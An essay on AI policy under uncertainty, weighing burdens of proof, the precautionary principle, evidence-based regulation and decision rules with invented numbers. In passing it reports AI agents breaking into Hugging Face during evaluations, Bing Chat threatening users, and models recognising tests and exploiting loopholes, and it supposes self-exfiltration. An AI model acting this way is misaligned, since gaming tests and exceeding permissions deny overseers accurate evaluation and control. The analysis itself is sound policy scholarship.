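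Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reports that early in 2026 an industry group called the Business Software Alliance urged Congress to override state AI laws issue by issue. Such a federal law would limit what a state's voters can decide. Anyone who defended it by saying that catastrophic risk is negligible would be using a low estimate to take a choice away from other people and, by Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, would have to justify that estimate.

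If the supporters of a restriction can't justify it, it remains unjustified, but that doesn't show it would do harm, just as a prosecutor's failure to prove guilt doesn't prove the defendant innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor make the separate claim that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, and they carry the burden of proof for it.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain more precisely which policies need an especially strong justification. They call these policies extraordinary interventions and give three marks, each a matter of degree:

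- **Precaution.** The policy restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, not harm that has happened or that someone has demonstrated. It is more extraordinary if a less restrictive policy could deal with the same risk.
- **Burdens on people who aren't directly responsible.** For example, the policy restricts a company because criminals might misuse its product.
- **Bypassing normal government.** The policy relies on unilateral power, such as an emergency declaration or an executive order.

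The more of these marks a policy has, the more evidence they require for it, but they don't rule out precaution. They place voluntary testing before release fairly low on the scale, and they call American export controls on chips a modest intervention.

The mark about responsibility fits misuse well but loss of control much less well. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal is to blame, and a ban on the model would also take it away from everyone who uses it honestly. But no outside criminal directed OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so a rule about how companies contain agents during evaluations would burden the party most responsible.

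The objection to bypassing normal government concerns the method, so a legislature can avoid it by passing a restriction in the ordinary way, as California's legislature did with the bill that Newsom vetoed. Kapoor and Narayanan think unilateral action tempts American presidents partly because the normal process has become so slow. Blocking every ordinary law may therefore make a unilateral order more likely.

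The marks also leave out how much a policy costs and how long it lasts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, acting on its own authority, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, then relaxed the order within three weeks. A treaty that permanently halted AI development could go through every national parliament and bypass nobody, but it would cost vastly more. Counting the marks is a reasonable start, but the bar should also depend on cost and duration.

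### Risks that people never agreed to

So far we have treated restriction as the thing that needs justifying. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on other people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI. They would die in an AI extinction along with everyone else, and no company has asked them whether they accept the risk. Reasonable people can reject a company's belief that its next model is safe, just as they can reject a 3% estimate of extinction.

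Some rules put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, would extend this to any activity that threatens health or the environment. AI companies have sometimes accepted a similar burden voluntarily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

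However, people impose small risks on each other all the time without asking for consent, as drivers do to pedestrians. Whether a risk is large enough to require consent depends partly on its probability, which nobody can estimate here. A slowdown also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die before a treatment arrives. So the lack of consent means that building AI needs a defence and isn't a neutral starting point, but it doesn't put the whole burden of proof on developers.

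The lack of consent supports disclosure much more clearly than it supports a ban. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) mentions a possible rule that people who expose others to an uncertain risk must give them the relevant information. They can follow this rule without knowing the probability of harm. The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) has a version for governments, which must notify other states in advance about activities that may significantly damage the environment across a border. The same reasoning applies to AI, because people who can't refuse a risk should at least be able to find out about it.

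### What can be undone

If a government restricts AI by mistake, a later government can usually lift the restriction, just as American courts and officials eventually reversed the controls on encryption. Nobody could correct the opposite mistake if it killed everyone. This is a good reason to act on weaker evidence when the feared harm is irreversible and the policy can be reversed.

The argument from irreversibility is weaker if the policy is likely to last. The surveillance powers that the FBI gained after the invention of dynamite lasted, and even Transformer, in an article calling for stronger AI regulation, concedes that laws are hard to undo. Suppose a mistaken rule costs $10 billion a year. The total is $20 billion if the government repeals it after two years, but $300 billion if repeal takes thirty. An expiry date makes the argument stronger, because officials then have to justify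 the rule again to keep it.

Irreversibility is more useful for comparing particular choices than for judging regulation as a whole. A company can't get back the copies of an open model once it has published it, but it can end a delay whenever it likes. If it waits three months and finds nothing wrong, it has lost three months. So the argument favours a short delay before an open release more than it favours a permanent licensing agency. Its support for a halt is mixed, because governments could resume development but couldn't bring back people who had died for lack of something the halted systems would have produced.

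A danger is not likely just because its harm would be permanent. Someone who cared only about permanence would have to ban anything with a conceivable chance of killing everyone, including some policies meant to prevent human extinction.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

On 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom's veto, Narayanan and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short statement on how lawmakers should use evidence. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't clearly understand the risks it addressed. They wanted more transparency from developers, a system of early warnings, and research on marginal risk, which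 is how much AI adds to the danger from existing tools such as search engines.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that if lawmakers set the standard too high, the evidence may never appear. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure. And a good safety record can hide a serious danger. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth. Even with a 10% chance of disaster on every flight, a shuttle would survive nine flights about 39% of the time.

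Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with earlier campaigns over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries emphasised doubt to delay regulation. They print three similar passages and invite readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from members of Congress who opposed California's AI bill in 2024.

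The close resemblance doesn't prove much, because people who are right to ask for more evidence use the same words. All four historical dangers were real, so to learn how often such requests are mistaken, we would also need to include scares that came to nothing. The evidence is different too, because there are no past extinctions from AI to study, whereas by 1965 doctors could count smokers who had died of lung cancer.

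The tobacco industry's history is more relevant to who holds the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company play down the dangers of smoking. He later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since the same demand keeps untested drugs off the market. But Green's company studied its own product and had an interest in what the public believed about it, and AI companies are in a similar position. Anthropic had a reason for withholding much of METR's evidence about its acceleration, but it isn't reasonable to blame outsiders for lacking evidence that a company keeps private.

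### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason against postponing process regulation, because process rules can supply the missing understanding.

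They propose fifteen measures, most of them requirements for developers. A developer would have to register its most advanced systems, assess their risks, allow an independent risk assessment, and report serious incidents. The law would also protect whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen measures as of February 2025, and the United States only one.

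Voluntary disclosure may not be enough, because companies can have a legal incentive not to write down problems. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that investigates a danger may therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked. A company gains less by not looking if every developer has to document its risks and courts can compare the results.

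They also answer the worry that reporting leads to heavier regulation, arguing that if it does, it will be because the reports persuaded officials to go further. This is mostly convincing, and it complicates Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about ever stricter controls, since controls might grow because the evidence has become more alarming rather than by themselves. But officials can also misread reports, or use them to justify something they already wanted.

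The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also favour incident reporting and think that a registry of capable models might help. The papers differ mainly over how much lawmakers need to know before acting. Laws often cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Bommasani and colleagues want more rigorous studies before anyone sets such criteria. Casper and colleagues would accept a rough threshold now, because setting it too low would mainly create some unnecessary paperwork.

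That seems right for a reporting duty, especially since the leading developers have already promised to do much of what it would require. It would be a bad argument for a ban on release, where a misplaced threshold could keep many harmless models off the market. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls on policymakers for transparency and for reporting by developers that generates evidence.

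### The evidence dilemma

Most of this dispute concerns the "evidence dilemma" that Ziosi sees behind California's transparency law. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because AI is improving rapidly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers therefore risk either entrenching measures that don't work or leaving society unprepared. Kapoor, Bommasani and Casper belonged to the writing group for their report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report doesn't recommend any particular policy.

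The evidence may not improve fast enough, though people who want to wait often assume that it will improve. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. If this continues, a government that waits could know less about future models than it now knows about current ones.

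Rules that produce evidence help only if the evidence arrives in time. Transformer makes this objection to Dario Amodei, who wants transparency laws first and stricter rules later if the evidence supports them. California passed its transparency law almost three years after ChatGPT's release, yet Amodei thought in early 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. If he was right, the stricter rules could easily come too late. This is a good objection to Amodei's plan, but it is weaker against someone who expects slow progress.

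Bommasani and colleagues suggest a blueprint that matches possible future conditions to policy responses, which could save time. A legislature could go further and pass the stricter rule in advance, to take effect only if a stated event occurs, such as a model copying itself to outside computers without permission. Lawmakers who disagree about how likely that event is might still agree on what to do if it happens. Somebody would have to notice the event and report it, so this approach also depends on disclosure.

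### The precautionary principle

Supporters of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious dangers before they have proof. Under the United Nations version, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective protection of the environment.

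This is a fairly modest rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that it only rules out uncertainty as a reason for inaction, while the Wingspread version puts more emphasis on acting. The rule would defeat the argument of someone who opposed every AI regulation until scientists were certain, but it does less against Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't ask for certainty. It also covers only "cost-effective" measures, and showing that a measure is cost-effective requires some idea of how much harm it would prevent. That is easy enough for a cheap reporting duty, but for a halt it brings back the original uncertainty about the size of the harm.

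Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument has several steps:

- The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
- It has spread beyond the environment to areas such as public health and biotechnology, so it can apply to AI.
- The alarm among AI experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.
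- Together with the human right to life, the principle requires states to act.

The first two steps are the most open to challenge, and Druzin and colleagues cite authorities on the other side. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. One legal scholar they cite thinks the principle applies only to the environment under general international law. They acknowledge that its exact meaning is unclear. Even if all four steps hold, the duty to act doesn't require any particular policy, and a state might be able to satisfy it with testing and disclosure.

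Sunstein has a more basic objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for regulating any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that such a principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden.

A strong precautionary principle would forbid continuing AI development, halting it, and licensing it, because each policy carries a speculative but plausible danger. Continued development might lead to a loss of control. A halt might delay medical treatments or let a less careful country take the lead. Licensing might leave a few companies supplying everyone, so that a single flaw spreads everywhere. In Sunstein's view, people find the principle helpful only because they look at some of the risks and ignore the others. Someone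 who counts possible deaths from AI but dismisses possible deaths from delay as speculation is doing this.

His objection defeats the principle as a slogan, but it doesn't show that all risks are equal. We can still ask which dangers have better evidence, which are permanent and which a policy would reduce. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein allows that officials who lack important information may sometimes need to eliminate the worst outcome. He considers the weaker versions of the principle sensible, and for those he suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

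### Matching the standard to the policy

The table combines Sunstein's scale with the reasons for unequal standards and applies them to the main policies. Legitimacy requires a higher standard of proof for policies that take more from people. The standard is lower for rules that inform people of the risks they face, because they haven't consented to those risks, and for rules that help researchers study the risks, because more evidence is needed. It is also lower for a policy that governments can easily end, if the harm it prevents is permanent.

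| Policy | What its supporters should have to show | Main reason for that standard |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The danger is plausible and the information would be useful | People didn't consent to the risk, and the reports produce evidence |
| Mandatory testing | The same, and that the tests measure something relevant | As for disclosure, but legitimacy matters more if a failed test blocks release |
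| Short delay before release | A specific concern about the model that the delay could help resolve | A company can end a delay but can't recall an open model |
| Permanent licensing | Good evidence of serious danger, and that licensing would reduce it | It limits many people's freedom and may be hard to repeal |
| Long halt | The same, with a case strong enough to outweigh very large losses | It takes the most from people, and some of the losses are permanent |

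None of these standards requires an agreed probability of extinction, though supporters of a halt will find it hard to make their case without at least a rough range. Some formal decision rules favour the status quo when probabilities are vague, but that preference needs its own justification.

An opponent of licensing can hold its supporters to the standard in the table without being selective, as long as he concludes only that they haven't justified licensing. If he adds that AI will be safe without it, or that licensing would make extinction more likely, he is making a forecast, and the same four tests apply to it as to theirs. He also can't use the standard for licensing to reject a duty to report accidents. Supporters of restriction are limited in the same way. They can ask for a three-month delay on fairly weak evidence because extinction is permanent, but they need much better evidence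 for a permanent delay.

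## Choose a way to decide when no probability is trusted

A government with no trusted estimate of the risk can ask how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. Sunstein recommends this method, known as break-even analysis, to regulators who can't put a number on a rule's benefits but can ask how large those benefits would have to be to justify the rule. The answer sometimes shows that a sharp disagreement about probabilities makes no difference to the decision.

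### The break-even probability

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has a probability p if the government does nothing. A policy costs c whether or not AI is dangerous, and it removes a share r of the risk. The policy then lowers the expected loss by p × r × L, and it is worthwhile if this is more than c. The break-even probability is therefore

c / (r × L).

The costs and effects below are invented, with the loss from a catastrophe set at 1,000 units.

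| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Mandatory testing | 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Long halt | 50 | 50% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both are above the 0.1% threshold for the disclosure duty and below the 10% threshold for the halt. If the invented costs were right, a government could therefore adopt the duty and reject the halt without deciding which group to believe. It would have to choose between them only for mandatory testing, because that threshold, 0.5%, lies between the two medians.

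The next table shows each policy's expected benefit minus its cost. The last column uses 12% because a quarter of the AI experts gave that figure or higher.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | +0.14 | +1.45 | +5.95 |
| Mandatory testing | −0.24 | +5 | +23 |
| Long halt | −48.1 | −35 | +10 |

Requiring tests when the risk is 0.38% wastes 0.24 units, while refusing them when it is 3% loses 5. If those are the only two possibilities, a government should refuse only if it is more than 95% sure of the lower figure. It has no good reason to be that sure, because the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate so far. With a halt, the larger mistake is adopting it when the risk is low. A government choosing between 0.38% and 12% should halt development only if it is at least 83% sure of the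 higher figure.

All of this depends on how large the loss is relative to the policy's cost. If the loss were a million units instead of 1,000, the halt would break even at 0.01%. People who count every future life that extinction would prevent can therefore justify a halt at almost any probability. But to be consistent, they also have to count the halt's effects on the distant future, and nobody knows whether those would be good or bad.

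The share of the risk that a policy removes is also hard to estimate. If testing removed only 2% of the risk, it would break even at a probability of 5%, and if it removed none, no probability would justify it. The calculation still requires forecasting, but it replaces a single argument about p(doom) with narrower questions about what a particular rule would do, and researchers can study some of those.

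### Doubt about the cost

The cost of mandatory testing is uncertain too. It might be small if developers already run most of the tests, or large if the tests delay useful products for months. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even probability moves in step with the cost:

| Cost of testing | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |

Testing is worthwhile on both medians at the lowest cost and on neither at the highest. Hundredfold uncertainty about the cost therefore matters as much as hundredfold uncertainty about the risk, though p(doom) gets far more attention.

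Sunstein (2014) describes regulations whose estimated benefits and costs both span wide ranges, and regulators may not be able to say which values are likelier. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that costs have this problem. They write that there is "no reliable way to quantify the benefits we forego" when a policy restricts access to AI, and they don't know how to quantify an unjustified limit on people's freedom either.

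They give these as reasons to abandon cost-benefit analysis for AI risk. But someone who agrees with them can't then reject mandatory testing by arguing that its economic cost would outweigh its benefits. That argument requires both an estimate of the cost and an upper limit on the risk.

Costs do have one practical advantage, since a government can learn about them by trying a policy. It could require tests for two years and measure the delays and expense, but it couldn't measure the effect on extinction in the same way.

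### Worst cases and regret

Some decision rules don't use a probability, but as the Center for Progressive Reform notes in an article about climate change, decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes.

The simplest rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. To apply it to mandatory testing, suppose that AI is either safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that a catastrophe will happen unless something prevents it. If AI is dangerous, the loss without testing is 1,000. Testing prevents the catastrophe in a fifth of cases and costs 1, so the expected loss with testing is 801.

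| | Loss without testing | Loss with testing |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 1,000 | 801 |
| AI is safe | 0 | 1 |

The worst outcome is 1,000 without testing and 801 with it, so a government that follows the worst-case rule requires the tests.

Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen policy and the smallest loss available in the same circumstances. A government that refuses testing has a regret of 199 if AI turns out to be dangerous, while one that requires testing has a regret of 1 if AI turns out to be safe, so this rule also favours testing.

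Now suppose testing could backfire. For example, companies might train their models to pass the required tests and inadvertently make them better at hiding dangerous behaviour. That adds a third possibility, in which AI would have been safe without the tests but causes a catastrophe because of them.

| | Loss without testing | Loss with testing | Regret without testing | Regret with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
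| AI is dangerous | 1,000 | 801 | 199 | 0 |
| AI is safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Testing backfires | 0 | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001 |

Adding one more row makes both rules favour refusing the tests. The worst outcome is now 1,001 with testing and 1,000 without, and the greatest regret is 1,001 with testing and 199 without. This happens even though no outcome has become more or less likely and nobody has said that a backfire is likely.

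One could answer by adding a fourth row, in which only testing prevents a catastrophe. The loss would be 1,000 without testing and 1 with it. Both rules would still narrowly favour refusal, because 1,001 is more than 1,000. When every policy could end in the same catastrophe, the worst-case rule favours the one with the smallest additional loss.

These rules avoid the argument about probabilities, but people can still argue about which possibilities belong in the table, and they can be just as selective about that. An opponent of testing might leave out the row where AI is dangerous because it is speculative, then include the row where testing backfires, which has even less evidence behind it. A supporter might do the opposite. Consistency requires holding both possibilities to the same standard, such as a plausible mechanism and some evidence for each step.

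The choice also depends on how bad each possibility would be. If a backfire caused an expected loss of 100 instead of 1,000, both rules would favour testing again. Someone who objects that a policy could backfire should therefore say how much harm that would do.

People who accept a range of probabilities can use a milder version of the worst-case rule. They work out each policy's expected loss at every probability in the range, then choose the policy whose highest expected loss is smallest. For the three policies in the first table, this amounts to acting on the highest estimate in the range. If the range is 0.38% to 3%, a government should require testing but not halt development. If the range extends to 12%, a halt is better than doing nothing. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. The rule can also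 lead someone to pay to avoid free information, which is awkward for a government that wants better evidence.

### Keeping things as they are

Another approach is to keep the current policy unless there is a clear reason to change it. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) develops a version of this based on Knight's idea of uncertainty. When the evidence doesn't determine one probability, a person has a set of admissible ones. Under Bewley's rule, the person leaves the status quo only for an option with a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

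Bewley used this rule to explain some ordinary behaviour. An investor will usually pass up a new opportunity that is hard to evaluate, because it would have to look profitable under every one of many different assumptions. People who disagree about the future also seldom bet on it, because they would do so only if the lowest probability that one of them accepted was above the highest that the other accepted.

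Suppose the admissible probabilities of an AI catastrophe run from 0.38% to 3%. With the invented costs, a disclosure duty is better than no policy throughout that range, so the government adopts it. Testing is slightly worse than no policy at the bottom of the range and better at the top, so the government doesn't introduce it. Opponents of restriction might like this result, but the same rule would keep testing if it were already compulsory, because repealing it would be worse at the top of the range.

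The choice of status quo matters even more with a halt. Suppose the range runs up to 12% and the only options are a long halt and continued development. Compared with continued development, a halt is worth −48.1 at the bottom of the range and +10 at the top, so a government that starts from continued development lets it continue. With the same evidence and the same rule, a government that starts from a halt stays halted, because resuming development is worth +48.1 at the bottom and −10 at the top.

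Continued AI development could be called the status quo, because companies are already doing it, or a new option, because it produces systems that have never existed. Bewley counts an option as new if it was previously unavailable, and says that turning down a new option means "carrying on with previous plans". A company that has been planning its next model for a year would carry on by training it, but that model is a new option for somebody who lives near a hospital it could be used to attack. Bewley's theory is about one person with one set of plans, so we can't use it to decide whose plans should count for a whole society.

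One could argue that a liberal state should, by default, leave people free to build things. That is a serious argument, but it rests on political principle rather than uncertainty. Bewley writes that the preference for the status quo "is not a consequence of rationality". It is an extra assumption, and someone who doesn't make it can be just as rational.

### Imprecise credences and cluelessness

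A person who accepts a range such as 0.38% to 12%, and refuses to pick a number inside it, has an imprecise credence. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) gives an example of why this is tempting. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, so it is natural to give a range such as 10% to 80%.

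In *Cluelessness*, Greaves uses imprecise credences to study how far ignorance of the distant future should affect decisions. Some of this ignorance doesn't matter to the decision. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her. The two possibilities are symmetrical, so they deserve equal probabilities and cancel out. Greaves agrees that always giving unknown possibilities equal probabilities leads to contradictions, as it does with the bloxors, but thinks a limited version of the rule works in cases like this.

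Other kinds of ignorance don't cancel out. In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one option will have much better long-run effects, different reasons to think that the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. For instance, donating bednets against malaria saves children's lives, but it also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Because these arguments are of different kinds, no symmetry justifies treating them as equally strong.

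Restricting AI seems to fit this description. Restrictions might help researchers make AI safe by giving them more time, but they might also concentrate power or help less careful developers catch up. Greaves doesn't discuss AI here, but says that large government decisions, such as whether to go to war or raise taxes for education, often have the same structure.

Mogensen considers a rule called maximality, under which an option is permissible unless another option is better on every probability in the set. This is like Bewley's rule without the preference for the status quo. If the range is 0.38% to 12% and the only options are a long halt and continued development, both are permissible. Greaves considers a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if no alternative beats it on *any* probability in the set. Under that rule, neither option is permissible. There may also be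 no definite answer about which option is permissible. None of these approaches makes continued development the only permissible option.

Considering more options can narrow the choice. With the invented numbers, a government that can choose only one policy should rule out doing nothing, because disclosure is better across the whole range. It should also rule out the halt, because testing is better at every probability below about 16%. That leaves disclosure and testing. So imprecise credences don't always lead to paralysis, and a supporter of a halt has to show that it is better than cheaper policies as well as doing nothing.

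Mogensen argues for a much deeper cluelessness. If the long-run future matters enough, a tiny change in the chance of human extinction can outweigh everything else a donation does. Nobody knows whether giving to a malaria charity raises or lowers that chance. Someone who cares only about doing the most good may therefore have no reason to prefer the malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. Mogensen also raises doubts about donations to reduce extinction risk, including the risk from AI, because there is little good evidence that such work succeeds.

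Cluelessness this deep would affect even a duty to disclose, since published details about a model might help a reckless company copy it. But Mogensen admits to having no proof that a rational person's range must be so wide, and relies largely on intuition. Greaves points out that people regularly make ordinary decisions of this kind without much worry. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

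Cluelessness can't support only one side of the AI debate. Someone who has no idea whether restricting AI would turn out better than going ahead also has no idea whether going ahead would turn out better. So an opponent of a halt who says that nobody can foresee its consequences can't also argue that development should continue because its consequences will be better. A supporter of a halt who says that nobody can foresee what AI will do has the same problem.

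### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow. You know about both in advance, and you care only about the money.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

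Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. If your credence is anything from 10% to 80%, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in that range and not at others. Maximality therefore lets you turn down Bet A and then Bet B. But taking both would have guaranteed you $5. Someone with a precise credence would never turn down both, because every probability is below 60% or above 40%.

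Defenders of imprecise credences could tell you to act on the midpoint of your range, 45%. Elga answers that this defeats the purpose, since you'd bet exactly like someone with a precise credence. They could also say that turning down Bet A commits you to taking Bet B. Elga replies that once you've turned down Bet A, your choice about Bet B has the same consequences as if you had never been offered Bet A. If you care only about money, it is hard to see why the earlier offer should matter.

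Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Mogensen accepts that the two bets show a fault in maximality but thinks the other rules have faults at least as serious.

Elga's argument wouldn't give governments a trusted probability even if it succeeded. He thinks each rational person has a precise credence, but leaves open whether people with the same evidence could rationally have different ones. A legislature whose members have credences of 0.1%, 3% and 20% still has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

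His example still shows that such a legislature can do better by voting on a package than by judging each policy by itself. Suppose one bill speeds up the approval of AI products, which gains 15 units if AI is safe and loses 10 if it is dangerous. Another pays for emergency defences, which gains 15 if AI is dangerous and loses 10 if it is safe. Members who require a bill to be better than doing nothing on every admissible probability might reject each one separately, but together the bills gain 5 units whether AI is safe or dangerous.

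### Policies that help across the range

If some policies are worthwhile on nearly any estimate, a government can adopt them without settling the argument about probabilities. In their 2024 essay on the blog AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor advised choosing policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

The break-even formula makes this condition precise. Suppose a policy also has a benefit b that doesn't depend on a catastrophe, such as fewer ordinary accidents. Its break-even probability becomes

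(c − b) / (r × L).

If b is at least as large as c, the policy is worth its cost even when the risk is zero. If new hospital software costs 2 units and prevents 3 units of damage from ordinary criminals, a hospital should buy it regardless of anyone's views on extinction. Testing that costs 1 unit and prevents 0.6 units of ordinary harm wouldn't meet the condition, but its break-even probability would fall from 0.5% to 0.2%, which is below both of the tournament's medians.

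In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide policies for resilience into four groups. They describe all but the last as "no regret" policies:

- **Protecting society in general**, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, for example by funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government and requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems.
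- **Direct measures against harm**, such as early warning systems, duties to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.
- **Spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely**, for example by promoting open models and having several regulators instead of one.

They set the last group apart because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Conflicts like this also make them doubt that compromise between the two camps would work in general.

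"No regret" is slightly too strong for the others, because money spent on an early warning system is wasted if there is never anything to warn about. The regret is small, though, and many of these measures have other uses. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so these measures can help stop a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

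Englander raised the main criticism of the 2024 advice, which is that it tests policies only against the low end of the range. Most of the resilience measures would also help if the risk is high, but they might not be enough. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the expected loss is 200 units. Disclosure lowers it to 190 at almost no cost, so it is well worth doing, but 95% of the expected loss remains. The following table shows how the main policies perform at both ends of the range.

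| Policy | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Costs little and helps with ordinary accidents | Gives warning, but removes little of the risk by itself |
| Resilience | Often pays for itself by reducing other harms | Helps against misuse, but perhaps little against AI that escapes control |
| Mandatory testing | Probably a small net cost | Helps more, if the tests work and companies can't game them |
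| Promoting open models | Probably helps | Could make things worse |
| Long halt | A very large cost | Could help the most, if other countries take part |

No policy in the table is strong enough for a high risk without being too burdensome for a negligible one. Resilience also depends on many bodies. Hospitals have to update their software, legislatures have to provide the money, and agencies have to share information. Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience is still much less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, despite the American government's underwhelming record. A fair comparison would use the defences a government is likely to build rather than those it could build in theory.

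Disclosure can also help a government decide whether to take more drastic action, such as halting development, a benefit the 5% figure leaves out. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 0.38% or 20%, and the two seem equally likely. A halt is then worth −48.1 units in the first case and +50 in the second, an average of about +1. If developers' reports could show which figure was right before the government had to decide, it would halt development only in the 20% case, and its expected gain would be 25 units. The information would therefore be worth about 24 units, nearly 500 times the cost of the disclosure duty. Even a 1% chance of getting it would be worth about 0.24 units, almost five times the cost.

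This calculation uses two made-up probabilities and assumes that the reports arrive in time. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because halting unnecessarily and failing to halt when needed would both cause large losses. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suggest judging every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. They point out that this can favour different policies, since open models make it easier for outside researchers to study the risks, while keeping models private may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

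Good defences would also weaken the case for a halt. If they removed 30% of the risk, a halt would prevent less, and its break-even probability would rise from 10% to about 14%. That rise depends on the defences being built, so an opponent of a halt has a strong reason to support spending on them.
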